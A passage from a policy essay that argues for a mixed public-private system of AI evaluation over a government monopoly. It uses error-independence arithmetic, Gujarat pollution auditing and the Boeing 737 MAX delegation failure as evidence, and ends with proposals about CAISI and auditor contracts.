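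However, nuclear plants change slowly, so inspectors can learn a design that will stay in use for decades. A public agency that took a year to hire each specialist would fall behind a company that replaces its models several times a year. Everyone who relies on a single inspector also shares that inspector's blind spots. If two evaluators each find 75% of hidden flaws and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only about 6%. If they use identical methods and miss the same flaws, they still miss 25%. This is a good reason to have several evaluators with different approaches, which a government monopoly would make less likely. A monopoly would also leave companies and the public with no independent view if ministers put pressure on the agency.

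In a mixed system, private evaluators would do most of the testing. A public body would set the criterion, approve the evaluators, recheck a sample of their work, read the unredacted reports and have the power to delay a release. The evidence best supports this design, because Gujarat's pollution auditors became more honest under the regulator's new system while still working for private firms.

A mix of public and private evaluation can fail if the public half is weak. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees approve much of the design of the 737 MAX on its behalf. In 2020, after the two crashes, a congressional investigation concluded that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest and that the regulator had not supervised it properly. The regulator had delegated so much that it was poorly placed to notice what the delegates left out. A government that wants to rely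 on private AI evaluators therefore has to keep enough specialists to do some evaluations itself, so CAISI's funding matters even to people who would prefer private testing.

The mix of institutions should depend on the type of system. Thousands of employers use hiring tools, and the tests are routine, so private auditors can do the work if a city assigns them to employers and rechecks some of the results. There are only a few frontier developers, and a mistake could be catastrophic, so a state institute could examine each of them directly, alongside one or two non-profits. Only part of an impact assessment can be outsourced. A consultant can gather the evidence, but someone whom the affected people can hold to account, such as an elected council, should decide whether to accept a harm.

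The six companies could adopt part of the mixed system without waiting for a law. The contracts they sign with their auditors this December could let each auditor send its full report to CAISI and tell CAISI if the company ends the contract early.
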